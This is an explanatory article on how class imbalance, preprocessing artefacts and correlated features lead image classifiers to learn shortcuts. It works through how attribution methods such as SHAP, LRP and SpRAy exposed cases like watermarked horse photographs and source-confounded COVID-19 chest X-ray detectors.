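# Class Imbalance, Preprocessing and Correlated Inputs: How Data Make Classifiers Unreliable and How Explanations Trace the Cause

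## What classifiers learn from data and what an explanation shows

A classifier is a computer program that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a patient's record, to one of a fixed set of classes. Developers usually build one with supervised machine learning, in which an algorithm learns the decision rule from examples whose class is already known. The algorithm adjusts the numbers inside a model until its outputs match the known classes as closely as possible. Developers then test the model on examples they held back from training. A classifier can do well on this test while relying on information its developers did not intend it to use. The cause is often in the data. One class may have far more examples than another, people may have altered the examples before training, or some inputs may vary together with the class or with each other. Researchers look for such faults with explanation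 methods, which describe what a model's output depends on, but the same conditions can also distort the explanations.

### Training and the held-back test

Suppose a fruit grower wants a classifier that detects a fungal infection on apple leaves. Her staff gather 1,000 photographs, 50 of infected leaves and 950 of healthy ones. The infected leaves come from a plant laboratory, where technicians photograph every leaf on a white tray. The staff photograph the healthy leaves while they are still on the tree.

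The training algorithm receives the pictures and labels, but not the reasons a leaf belongs to its class, so it fits whatever separates the two sets. The white tray separates them perfectly, while brown spots do so only fairly well because early infections show few spots and sunburn can look similar. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) explains that classifiers often come to rely on a cue like the tray because it may be easier to learn than the intended property and may be less noisy.

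Developers usually split their examples at random, train on one part and test on the other. This exposes memorisation, since a model that had only stored its training pictures would fail on new ones, but it can't show whether the model recognises the infection or the tray, because the infected leaves in both parts lie on trays. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates the problem with a small neural network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network easily classified new pictures with the same arrangement, but did no better than guessing when the experimenters moved the shapes. It could have classified the original pictures by shape, location or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), and testing it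 on more pictures from the same source could not show which it used. That takes data from a different source or deliberately altered data, such as, in the grower's case, photographs of infected leaves on the tree.

### Imbalance, preprocessing and correlation in one dataset

Class imbalance is a large difference in the number of examples per class. The imbalance ratio is the size of the larger class divided by the size of the smaller, so the grower's is 950 to 50, or 19. Imbalance can also occur between groups, which are sets of examples that share both a class and a value of some other attribute. Class and background define four groups of leaves here, and two are empty because the grower has no healthy leaf on a tray and no infected leaf on a tree. If she bought 900 more laboratory photographs to balance the classes, those two groups would still be empty.

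Preprocessing is every change people make to the data between collection and training, such as cropping or scaling images. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (Hwang, Bell and colleagues, 2025) describes how analysts working with tables of records routinely sort ages into ranges (binning) or merge small categories into one called "other". Such steps can introduce new differences between the classes. If the laboratory's camera takes larger pictures than the staff's phones, and a script shrinks everything to one size, the shrinking averages away more of the fine grain in the laboratory pictures. The classes then differ in graininess, even if the grower cuts the tray out of every image.

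Resampling is preprocessing that deals with imbalance. The grower could include each infected photograph 19 times, delete most of the healthy ones, or synthesise new infected examples with a method called SMOTE, which places artificial points between real neighbours. If she copies photographs before splitting the data, copies of the same photograph end up in both the training and the test part. Information from the test data then reaches the training data and inflates the test score, a problem called leakage.

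Correlated inputs are input features that vary together, so that one partly predicts another. Suppose the grower measures the area of brown spots, the share of the leaf that has turned yellow, and the brightness of the background in every picture, then trains the classifier on these three numbers instead of the pictures. The fungus causes both spots and yellowing, so the two rise and fall together. Background brightness correlates with both, and with the class, only because the laboratory uses trays.

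### Accuracy, AUC and calibration

If 950 of 1,000 leaves are healthy, a program that answers "healthy" for every leaf is 95% accurate but never finds an infection. *Restoring balance* (2024), a theoretical study of imbalanced training data, derives the general result that under heavy imbalance, accuracy reflects only how well a model handles the larger class, even if the model guesses at random on the smaller one.

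Most classifiers produce a score or a probability before they assign a class, and two other measures use that number. The first is AUC, the "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. The grower can form 50 × 950 = 47,500 pairs of an infected and a healthy leaf, and AUC is the share of pairs that the model ranks correctly, with ties counting half. The program that always answers "healthy" gives every leaf the same score, so its AUC is 0.5, the same as random guessing. The second measure is calibration, which is how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. If a calibrated model gives a group of leaves a 20% chance of infection, about one in five of them is infected. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Van Calster,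 Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, point out that dividing all of a cancer model's probabilities by 100 would leave its AUC unchanged, although every patient would then appear safe.

Some researchers call AUC misleading when one class is rare, because it does not show what share of flags are false alarms. Suppose the grower picks a threshold that catches 45 of the 50 infected leaves and wrongly flags 10% of the 950 healthy ones. That makes 95 false alarms, about two thirds of all flags. Van Calster and colleagues reply that AUC measures ranking, not usefulness, whether or not the classes are balanced. The usual substitute is the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots the share of flags that are correct against the share of positives found. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proved in *A Closer Look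 at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* that this measure is not generally better under imbalance. It gives more credit for correcting ranking mistakes among high-scoring examples, whereas AUC credits every correction equally, so the choice between them depends on the use.

The choice of measure makes no difference for the tray, because a model that detects only white trays would reach an AUC of 1 on the grower's test photographs, and its probabilities could also be perfectly calibrated on them.

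### Signal, artefact and shortcut

The signal is the property of the input that the makers want the classifier to use, here the damage the fungus does to the leaf. An artefact is a feature of the data that comes from how people collected or prepared them, such as the tray or the difference in graininess. A shortcut is a decision rule that works on the available data by using an artefact or some other unintended cue. Because a shortcut is part of the model rather than the data, a dataset can contain an artefact that a particular model does not use.

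Shortcuts are also called Clever Hans effects, after a horse in Germany in the early 1900s that appeared to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with his hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans was reacting to small, involuntary changes in the questioner's posture and face as the taps neared the right number. Hans answered 89% of questions correctly when he could see the questioner and 6% when he could not. Pfungst found the cue by removing it, and many checks on classifiers use the same method.

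Whether a cue counts as unintended can depend on the user's purpose. The Darmstadt survey distinguishes correlations that arise from sampling, like the tray, from those that exist in the world. Its example of the second kind is a classifier that uses the background to separate waterbirds from landbirds. Waterbirds do spend more time on water, so the background will stay predictive in new photographs. It is still a shortcut if the user wants to classify birds by their bodies, but if the user wanted to classify by habitat, the background would be the relevant feature and the body the spurious one. Geirhos and colleagues likewise write that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder".

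The same could happen in the orchard if the fungus thrives in shade and a classifier learns to associate it with dim light in photographs taken on the tree. This would help a grower decide which rows to spray, probably next year as well, but it would be a fault for a plant inspector who must certify a single leaf. Whether relying on dim light is a fault depends on the task, so no calculation on the data alone can settle it.

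### Five kinds of explanation

An attribution gives each input feature a score for its part in a prediction. A heatmap shows these scores over an image, with strong colours on the pixels that score highest. Some methods compute the scores using the internal workings of a neural network. For example, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output score backwards, layer by layer, to the inputs. Other methods need only the model's outputs.

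One of these is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* as a way to approximate any classifier near a single example. For a photograph, LIME divides the picture into patches, makes many variants with random patches greyed out, and runs the classifier on each variant. It then fits a simple linear model to the outputs, counting variants closer to the original more heavily. The linear model's weights are the explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-back messages. LIME highlighted words such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. On the grower's leaves, LIME might well highlight patches of tray. It would be much less useful for the graininess, which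 covers the whole picture. Similarly, Ribeiro and colleagues note that if a model labels sepia photographs "retro", no set of patches can explain why.

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed, takes its scores from game theory. The Shapley value divides the winnings of a team among its players. In SHAP the players are the features, and each feature receives its average contribution over all the orders in which features could be added:

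$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here N is the set of all features, S is a set of features that does not contain i, and v(S) is the model's expected output when only the features in S are known. The fraction is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i. Most models cannot run with features missing, so SHAP commonly fills in the missing values from reference examples, called the background data, and averages the outputs.

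Two features can be added in only two orders. Suppose the model's average output is 0.05, and for one leaf the output is 0.35 when only the spot area is known, 0.25 when only the yellowing is known, and 0.85 when both are known. Spot area contributes 0.35 − 0.05 = 0.30 if it is added first and 0.85 − 0.25 = 0.60 if it is added second, so its score is the average, 0.45. Yellowing contributes 0.20 if added first and 0.50 if added second, so its score is 0.35. The two scores add up to 0.80, the difference between the output for this leaf and the average output. SHAP scores always add up to this difference.

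Permutation importance describes a model's behaviour over a whole dataset. *Permutation feature importance*, a documentation page for the Python library scikit-learn, describes the procedure. The analyst computes the model's score, then shuffles one column at random and recomputes the score, several times over. The importance is the original score minus the average score after shuffling. If shuffling spot area lowers AUC from 0.90 to 0.75, the importance of spot area is 0.15. The choice of score can matter a good deal when classes are unequal, because shuffling any column can only slightly lower the accuracy of a model that calls nearly every leaf healthy. The result also applies only to the model tested. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018) stress in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* that two models that predict equally well may rely on quite different inputs. They use a ratio instead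 of a difference, so a value of 2 means that shuffling doubles the model's error.

A counterfactual explanation is a minimally changed version of an input that changes the classifier's prediction. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of a loan applicant with an income of £30,000 who learns that the bank would have approved the loan with an income of £45,000. For an infected leaf, a counterfactual might be the same picture with the tray replaced by foliage and the spots left alone, which the classifier now labels "healthy". This would show that the classifier relies on the tray. A counterfactual explanation describes only the model, and Wachter and colleagues note that one can produce it without knowing what causes what in the world.

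### Which inputs the model uses, and which carry information

People use attributions to find out which inputs a model relies on and which inputs carry information about the class. These two questions often have the same answer, so they are easy to confuse, but correlated inputs can make the answers differ.

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trace the difference within SHAP to how it fills in absent features. Suppose a model's output is the spot area, measured in standard deviations from the average, and yellowing has no weight. One leaf is two standard deviations above the average on both measurements, which have a correlation of 0.8. If SHAP draws the absent values without regard to the known ones, yellowing gets a score of 0 and spot area gets 2, which correctly reflects what the model uses. If SHAP instead draws values that fit the known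 ones, yellowing gets some of the credit. A very yellow leaf probably has many spots, so knowing the yellowing alone raises the expected output from 0 to 1.6 (if the two measurements follow a joint normal distribution). Averaging over both orders in which the measurements can be added gives yellowing 0.8 and spot area 1.2, so yellowing receives 40% of the credit even though the model doesn't use it.

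Chen and colleagues found the same thing in health survey data on 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years, leaving out body mass index. The first kind of SHAP gave body mass index a score of zero. The second gave it some importance because it correlates with features that were in the model, such as waist circumference.

They argue that each version suits a different purpose, and their two experiments support this reasonably well. With a model of loan defaults, they set each applicant's highest-scoring features to the average, one after another, and the predicted risk fell much further when they chose the features by the first kind of score. In the other experiment, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 out of 1,000 genes, and the second kind of score recovered more of the 40. The first kind therefore suits a rejected applicant, who needs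 to know about the bank's model, and the second suits a biologist, who cares about the genes rather than the model.

Feature attributions depend on several choices, including how to treat absent features. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, concludes that all of them rely on assumptions, and that attributions can be interpreted causally only under further assumptions that few studies state. It cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

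A shortcut is a cue that the model uses and that goes with the class in the available data, so identifying one requires an answer to both questions. For the tray, the grower can answer the second without a model by counting how many leaves of each class lie on one. Inferring the answer from an attribution is riskier. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, list LRP, LIME, SHAP, permutation importance and counterfactual explanations among the methods that can give weight to a suppressor, an input that has no statistical association with the class and helps the model only by cancelling noise in another input. A high score on a feature that looks irrelevant may therefore point to a shortcut, or to a model that is correcting for a nuisance as it should.

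## Horse photographs with a copyright tag

PASCAL VOC 2007 is a set of 9,963 photographs that computer vision researchers used for years to compare object recognition programs. Each photograph shows objects from one or more of 20 classes, such as horses, boats and aeroplanes. About a fifth of the horse pictures carry a copyright tag from an online archive of horse photographs. The tag is a small line of text at the bottom of the picture, often in the left corner. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues report in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) that nobody noticed the tags for almost a decade, until heatmaps of one classifier revealed them.

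The classifier was a Fisher vector model, a type that was common before neural networks replaced it. It measures edge patterns in many small patches, summarises them separately for the whole picture and for seven parts of it, and gives each number in these summaries a weight for or against "horse". The researchers compared it with a neural network pretrained on the much larger ImageNet collection and then trained further on PASCAL VOC. On the test pictures of horses, average precision (a summary of the precision-recall curve) was similar, at 80.45% for the Fisher vector model and 81.60% for the network. Over all 20 classes, the Fisher vector model scored much lower, at 60% against 72%.

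In the heatmaps, the network's highest scores lay on the horse and rider, but on tagged pictures the Fisher vector model's lay on the tag. After the researchers edited the tag out of a horse picture, the Fisher vector model no longer classified it as a horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the Fisher vector model classified the car as a horse. These results come from individual pictures, and the paper does not give an average precision for the whole test set with the tags removed. It does report that the Fisher vector model recognised a considerably larger share of tagged horse pictures than untagged ones, while the network did about equally well on both.

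The tag can't account for the whole score, since a program that flagged only tagged pictures would miss four in five horse pictures. Many of the untagged horse pictures show riding competitions, and the model also relied on the hurdles. It recognised boats largely by the water in the lower half of the picture, and it classified a shipwreck on land as an aeroplane. The test could not expose any of this, as with the grower's tray, because the tag is about as common in the test pictures as in the training pictures.

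Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest two reasons why only one of the models used the tag. The Fisher vector model computes separate features for each part of the picture, so it can attach a large weight to text-like edges in one corner. The network had already learned from ImageNet what horse-like animals look like, since ImageNet has classes for zebras and sorrel horses. Both reasons are plausible, but the researchers did not test them separately.

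### How LRP divides up a score

Layer-wise relevance propagation produced these heatmaps. On the way back from the output, each neuron divides the share of the score it has received, called its relevance, among the neurons that feed into it, in proportion to what each of them contributed:

$$R_i=\sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{k} z_{kj}}\,R_j$$

Here R_j is the relevance of neuron j, and z_ij is neuron i's contribution to neuron j, usually the activation of i times the weight of the connection. The shares of a neuron's relevance that go back to the previous layer add up to one, so the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, and the pixel scores add up to the output score. This is called conservation.

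Suppose a tiny network has two inputs and two neurons between the inputs and the output. The inputs are a tag with strength 1 and a horse's outline with strength 2. The first neuron gives the tag a weight of 4 and the outline a weight of 1, so its activation is 4 + 2 = 6. The second uses weights of 1 and 1.5, so its activation is 1 + 3 = 4. The output adds the first activation to half of the second, which gives 6 + 2 = 8.

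In the backward pass, the first neuron receives a relevance of 6 and the second a relevance of 2. The tag contributed 4/6 of the first neuron's activation and 1/4 of the second's, so its relevance is 4 + 0.5 = 4.5. The outline receives 2 + 1.5 = 3.5, and the two add up to 8 again.

Without the tag, this network's output would be 3.5, so removing the tag lowers the output by exactly the tag's relevance. In a real network the two amounts can differ, because changing the picture can switch neurons on or off. A heatmap therefore gives reason to expect that removing the tag will change the output, and editing the picture tests whether it does.

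The rule can inflate scores when contributions have opposite signs. If a neuron with a relevance of 2 received contributions of +5 and −4, the rule would assign them scores of +10 and −8. Several variants avoid this. The one Lapuschkin and colleagues used for their network would assign +4 and −2. For the Fisher vector model, they spread the relevance of each patch evenly over its pixels, which made the heatmaps coarser. How a heatmap looks therefore depends partly on the variant the analyst chooses.

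### Clustering the heatmaps

Reading heatmaps one by one is slow. To survey whole classes, Lapuschkin and colleagues developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which groups the heatmaps of a class so that a person only has to inspect a few groups.

The analyst first computes an LRP heatmap for every picture in the class and shrinks each one to the same small grid. The researchers used 20 by 20 cells and got similar results with grids from 5 by 5 to 50 by 50. The analyst then links each heatmap to the ones most similar to it and looks for groups with many links inside and few to the outside. Spectral clustering finds these groups using the eigenvalues of a matrix built from the links. Every completely separate group adds one eigenvalue of zero. If four heatmaps are linked in two pairs, for example, the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2, and the jump after the second one indicates two groups.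 Groups in real data usually have some links between them, so the analyst looks for a jump after several eigenvalues close to zero. Finally, the analyst looks at the pictures in the groups that are well separated from the rest.

For the Fisher vector model and horses, this gave four groups. In one, the relevance lay on horses and riders, and in another, on hurdles. The other two contained tagged pictures, one group in portrait format and the other in landscape, presumably because shrinking pictures of different shapes to the same grid puts the tag in different places. Clustering the photographs themselves did not separate the tagged ones, because the tag covers few pixels and the photographs grouped by colour and composition instead.

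SpRAy also revealed a fault in the neural network, which had looked like the sounder of the two models. The network needs square inputs, so the researchers had padded each picture by repeating its edge pixels. For an aeroplane in flight, this adds plain blue strips above and below. Nobody had spotted a problem when inspecting heatmaps from all 20 classes by hand, but the clustering separated a small group of aeroplane pictures with high relevance along the top and bottom edges. When the researchers filled the strips in other ways, random noise lowered the aeroplane score most, and sky blue lowered it much less than random colours did. On pictures without aeroplanes, plain strips of a suitable colour raised the aeroplane score. The strips were an artefact of preprocessing, though the network did not depend mainly on them.

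Clustering can reveal an artefact that people miss when they inspect heatmaps one at a time. A bright edge in a single heatmap is easy to dismiss as noise, but clustering groups the heatmaps that share it. Researchers have since applied the method to other data, including heatmaps of brain scans. However, it depends on the artefact being present in only some of the pictures. In the apple grower's data, every infected leaf lies on a white tray, so the heatmaps of that class would probably form one large group with nothing unusual about it. The method could also miss an artefact that changes position from picture to picture, because it compares heatmaps cell by cell.

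### Searching ImageNet and correcting the model

Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, applied SpRAy to a network trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Comparing the eigenvalues of so many classes by eye is impractical, so they gave each class a separability score, which is high when its groups of heatmaps are far apart relative to the spread within each group. People then inspected the highest-scoring classes.

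The researchers found a watermark on pictures of garbage trucks and Chinese characters across pictures of cartons. Many laptop pictures showed the same computer-drawn lid from the same angle, and some pictures of stoles (a kind of shawl) showed them on mannequins, whose heads received high relevance. To check the ranking, they searched by hand through the 20 highest-scoring classes, the 20 lowest and 63 chosen at random. A high score was a good sign of a suspicious cue, but even some of the lowest-scoring classes had one. In the "swimming trunks" class, the two most distinct groups contained good pictures of trunks. The suspicious group, in which the relevance lay on bare male torsos, came third, so a person still has to decide which groups are a problem.

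An experiment with handwritten digits shows more directly that the method can miss a network's reliance on colour. For each of the ten digits, the researchers coloured 20% of that digit's images and trained a network. They then tested each network on images that were all coloured to see how far it relied on colour. Most of the networks that relied on it had a high separability score. The network trained with coloured eights relied on it too, often mistaking other coloured digits for eights, but its score was close to zero.

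Anders and colleagues also tried a method that other researchers had developed to detect sabotage by finding outliers in a network's internal activations. When they put a small grey square on pictures from other classes and relabelled these "airplane", the method picked out the altered pictures perfectly, with an AUC of 1. When they put the same square on a quarter of the real airplane pictures, its AUC was 0.5, no better than chance. They suggest that a real airplane picture with a grey square still looks like an airplane to the network, whereas a relabelled picture of a frog, for example, does not. Natural artefacts are like the squares on real airplane pictures, because the tagged horse pictures do show horses.

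Once they know the artefact, the researchers can correct the model in two ways. One is to add the artefact to pictures from other classes and continue training, so that it no longer indicates a class. The other needs no further training. The researchers find the direction in a layer's activations that best separates examples with the artefact from examples without it, and set every example to the same value along this direction:

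$$h(x)=x-v(v^{\top}x)+v(v^{\top}z)$$

Here x is the activation vector, v is a unit vector in the artefact direction, and z is the average activation of clean examples. If v is (1, 0), z is (1, 2) and x is (5, 3), the corrected activation is (1, 3). The first number changes to the clean average and the second stays the same.

It is hard to measure whether a correction has worked, because the artefact helps on the ordinary test pictures and a successful correction may lower the test score. Anders and colleagues therefore also tested on data in which every example had the artefact. Some of the digit networks were right only 10% of the time when every image was coloured, and further training brought all of them close to their usual 99%. On ImageNet, adding artefacts directly to the pictures clearly helped with the Chinese characters and a jigsaw pattern, but hardly at all with the garbage truck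 watermark. Adding them to the activations worked much better, provided the researchers chose a suitable layer.

The second method also did well on ImageNet, but the test was less demanding because the researchers simulated the artefact by shifting activations along v, the same direction that the correction neutralises. Success there does not prove that v represents the artefact, so they also checked heatmaps, which mostly suggested that it does. In one case, however, all the stole pictures with rounded corners showed the same person in the same blue stole, and in one layer the correction reduced the relevance of the stole instead of the corners. When an artefact always occurs together with something else, examples alone are not enough to identify which of the two the method should remove.

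Pahde et al. (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, found and reduced models' reliance on artefacts in four medical datasets. The models included Vision Transformers, a newer type of network.

### Models trained without class labels

The classifiers so far learned from labelled pictures. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, looked for similar faults in unsupervised models, which learn without class labels. One of their cases was industrial inspection, where defects are rare and varied, so a model often sees only faultless products in training and scores new pictures by how unusual they are. The researchers built a simple model of this kind, whose anomaly score is roughly the distance to the most similar training pictures, pixel by pixel. It did well on five types of product, including bottles and pills, with an average F1 score of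 0.92. (F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of defects found, and 1 is perfect.)

An adapted version of LRP explains an anomaly score by dividing it first among the nearby training pictures and then among the pixels. An added step converts the picture into coarse and fine patterns and back again, which leaves the model's output unchanged but lets LRP assign relevance to levels of detail as well as to places. The heatmaps covered the real defects, but part of the score came from fine grain all over the picture.

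The grain depended on how the researchers had shrunk the photographs. When they switched to a better method that smooths the picture as it shrinks, the model's F1 score fell from 0.92 to 0.80 and the share of defects it missed rose from 4% to 26%, because the new method removed the grain that had pushed scores above the threshold. The F1 score of PatchCore, a more sophisticated model, fell from 0.92 to 0.85. Slightly blurring all pictures, in both training and use, raised the two models' F1 scores under the new method to 0.93 and 0.96.

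The other cases concern foundation models, which developers train once on a very large collection and then reuse for many tasks. An image foundation model turns each picture into a list of numbers, called a representation, and other developers can train small classifiers on these numbers. The model itself produces no class score to explain, so Kauffmann and colleagues explained why it represents two pictures as similar. They measured similarity by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products. Their method, BiLRP, assigns relevance to pairs of locations, one in each picture.

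Suppose one number in the representation is 4 for the first X-ray and 2 for the second. Printed text contributes 3 of the 4 and 1.5 of the 2, and the lungs contribute the rest. This number adds 4 × 2 = 8 to the similarity. Text paired with text accounts for 3 × 1.5 = 4.5 of the 8, lungs paired with lungs for 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, and the two pairs of text with lungs for 1.5 each. BiLRP adds up such products over the whole representation.

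The researchers applied BiLRP to CLIP, a foundation model trained to match pictures from the internet with their captions, and found that it represented two pictures of garbage trucks similarly largely because both had a logo in the lower left corner. They then trained a classifier on CLIP's representation to distinguish eight types of truck, and pasted such a logo onto every test picture. Accuracy fell from 85.0% to 80.5%, and 55% of the errors were now other trucks misclassified as garbage trucks. SimCLR and Barlow Twins, which learned from pictures without captions, lost almost no accuracy.

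Barlow Twins and SimCLR had a different weakness. Their similarity scores for pictures of fish relied on the people holding the fish. The accuracy of a fish classifier fell from 83.1% to 75.6% with Barlow Twins and from 82.2% to 78.6% with SimCLR on pictures with people, chosen and weighted so that a person no longer indicated the species. The evidence that people caused the drop is stronger for Barlow Twins, which reached 81.1% on pictures without people. SimCLR reached only 78.4% on those, so people can't fully explain its drop.

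Kauffmann and colleagues conclude that such faults come less from the data than from the way the models learn. CLIP learns to match pictures with their captions, and text in a picture helps it do so. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn to match different crops of the same picture, and a person in the middle is often enough to match them. This explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't prove it, because CLIP also learned from a different collection of pictures.

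Kauffmann and colleagues trained a classifier to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays, using the representation from PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP further trained on radiology images and captions. The positive images all came from a public collection on GitHub, and most of the negative ones came from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). In the preprint, the classifier's average accuracy across the two classes was 88.6%, and it raised false alarms on 14% of the 70 negative test images. All of these were among the 25 negatives from GitHub, where the false alarm rate was 40%. That rate is imprecise because there were so few images, but the classifier made no errors on the 45 negatives from the NIH.

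BiLRP had pointed to the likely cause without information about where the images came from. It showed that PubMedCLIP represented pairs of positive X-rays as similar because of their printed annotations. LRP heatmaps of the finished classifier also highlighted annotations, including marks in the upper right corner that counted as evidence against COVID-19. Negative images from GitHub had different marks. The researchers had repeated the test on the horse photographs with the tag removed, but they did not do the same with the X-ray annotations, so the evidence here is the heatmaps and the pattern of errors.

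*How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*, an article from BIFOLD, the researchers' institute in Berlin, attributes PubMedCLIP's reliance on text to CLIP and calls such foundation models a "single point of failure". A classifier trained on a representation can only use what the representation contains. If text is prominent in it and the signal is faint, every new classifier is likely to use the text wherever it correlates with the class. A new classifier's developers may never see the original training data, and their own test images may carry the same text.

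Developers can correct each classifier separately, but they would have to repeat the work for every new task. Kauffmann and colleagues prefer to correct the foundation model. When they removed the five components of an early layer of CLIP that responded most to text, the truck classifier reached 85.0% accuracy on pictures with the added logo, the same as the original CLIP's accuracy on pictures without the logo. Removing 20 components lowered accuracy to 81.2% with or without the logo. Correcting the foundation model affects everyone who uses it, including those who need it to recognise text.

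## COVID-19 chest X-rays collected from different sources

During 2020, many research groups trained networks to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays, hoping to help hospitals that had too few laboratory tests. X-rays of COVID-19 patients were also scarce, and researchers usually took them from a public GitHub collection, whose maintainers had gathered them from scientific articles and websites. They took negative examples from large archives from before the pandemic. Kauffmann and colleagues trained their X-ray classifier on a similar mixture.

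DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt a dataset of this kind to find out what such networks learn. They combined 408 images from the GitHub collection, 312 of them positive, with 112,120 negative images from ChestX-ray14, an archive from the NIH's hospital. Any systematic difference between the two sources, such as in equipment, patient posture or image cropping, then predicts the class.

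The imbalance ratio is about 360, but equal class sizes would not solve the problem. The first row of this table gives the real counts, and the other two show what would happen under two kinds of balancing.

| | GitHub, positive | GitHub, negative | NIH, positive | NIH, negative | Images whose source predicts their class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As collected | 312 | 96 | 0 | 112,120 | 99.9% |
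| Negatives deleted at random until the classes are equal | 312 | 0 | 0 | 312 | 100% |
| Equal classes within each source | 156 | 156 | 156 | 156 | 50% |

Random deletion would probably remove all 96 negative images that came from GitHub, because they are a very small share of the negatives. The source would then predict the class slightly better. Copying the positive images 360 times would not help, since every copy also comes from GitHub. Only the last row would break the link between source and class, but it requires COVID-19 X-rays from an archive that predates the disease and so has none.

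Some training methods are designed to keep information about the source out of a network's internal representation. Here, removing all of that information would also remove almost all information about the disease. Janizek made the same point in a news article from the Allen School (2021), the University of Washington's computer science school, saying that such techniques can reduce weaker associations but fail when source and diagnosis match perfectly.

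### Testing on X-rays from other hospitals

DeGrave and colleagues used DenseNet-121, an architecture shared by several published COVID-19 detectors, and pretrained it on ImageNet. They repeated the training with different random splits, keeping all of a patient's X-rays in the same part of each split. The average AUC on held-out images from the same sources was 0.992.

They then tested the networks on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. The 1,596 positive images came from the BIMCV-COVID-19+ collection, and the negative ones came from PadChest, an archive of 96,270 images from one hospital. The AUC fell to 0.76, so the networks lost about half of their advantage over guessing.

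The researchers had expected the Spanish data to contain fewer artefacts, because both collections came from one region and were published by one research team. But networks trained on the Spanish data did no better, with an AUC of 0.995 on held-back Spanish images and 0.70 on the GitHub and NIH images. The Spanish positives came from several hospitals and a later period. They also differed in X-ray view. According to the counts in DeGrave and colleagues' supplement, the beam had passed through the patient from front to back in 58% of the positive images and 5% of the negative ones. The difference ran the opposite way in the other dataset, where the beam had taken this direction in 26% of the GitHub images and 40% of the NIH images. A network that learned from the Spanish data to associate this view with COVID-19 would therefore do worse on the GitHub and NIH images.

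The researchers checked two other possible causes of the fall in AUC. The first was that large networks might be especially prone to shortcuts, but two simpler models generalised no better. The second was a difference in what "positive" meant. X-rays in scientific articles tend to show visible disease, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, so some of those patients may have had clear lungs. But when the researchers counted Spanish images as positive only if a radiologist had noted possible signs of COVID-19, the AUC still fell from 0.973 to 0.74. This leaves shortcuts as the best explanation, though only by elimination.

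Even a smaller fall would not have shown that the networks avoided shortcuts, because a shortcut can work in both datasets. DeGrave and colleagues trained other networks to recognise the patient's sex and the direction of the beam, and these reached an AUC of at least 0.949 even on the dataset they had not seen. In both datasets, the share of women is about eight percentage points lower in the source of the positives than in the source of the negatives, so guessing "positive" for every man would give an AUC of about 0.54. That cue is weak, but its effect would look like real performance in an external test. Patients' position in the image also differed in a similar way in both datasets. The researchers conclude that only a minority of the networks' performance came from signs of COVID-19. This seems likely, although none of their tests measures that share directly.

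External testing shows how much of a classifier's performance remains when the X-rays come from a new source. It doesn't identify which cue caused a drop, and it misses any shortcut present in both the old and new data.

### Heatmaps, translated images and swapped markers

To find the cues, DeGrave and colleagues drew heatmaps with a method called expected gradients, which compares an image with many reference images:

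$$\phi_i(x)=\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D,\;\alpha\sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i-x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

Here x is the X-ray, x′ is a reference image drawn from the background data D, f is the network's output, and α is a random fraction of the way from x′ to x. The score of pixel i is its difference from the reference, multiplied by how strongly the output changes with that pixel between x′ and x.

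Suppose an image has two pixels, a marker with brightness 3 and a piece of lung with brightness 2, and the model squares the marker's brightness and adds the lung's, so the output is 3² + 2 = 11. As the image changes steadily from a black reference image to the actual one, the output's sensitivity to the marker rises from 0 to 6. It averages 3, so the marker's score is 3 × 3 = 9. The sensitivity to the lung is always 1, so the lung's score is 1 × 2 = 2. If the reference image had the same marker, the marker would score 0. The researchers used negative training images as references, so their heatmaps show what distinguishes an X-ray from typical negative ones.

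The heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also frequently highlighted laterality markers, the letters or tokens that label the patient's left or right side. The style of these markers differed between the sources. High scores also appeared on image edges, the diaphragm, the outline of the heart, and arrows and notes that occurred only in the GitHub images. In one positive X-ray, the highest scores were in the bottom corners. To check the heatmaps, the researchers replaced the highest-scoring 10% of pixels in 100 images, which changed the output more than replacing random pixels did.

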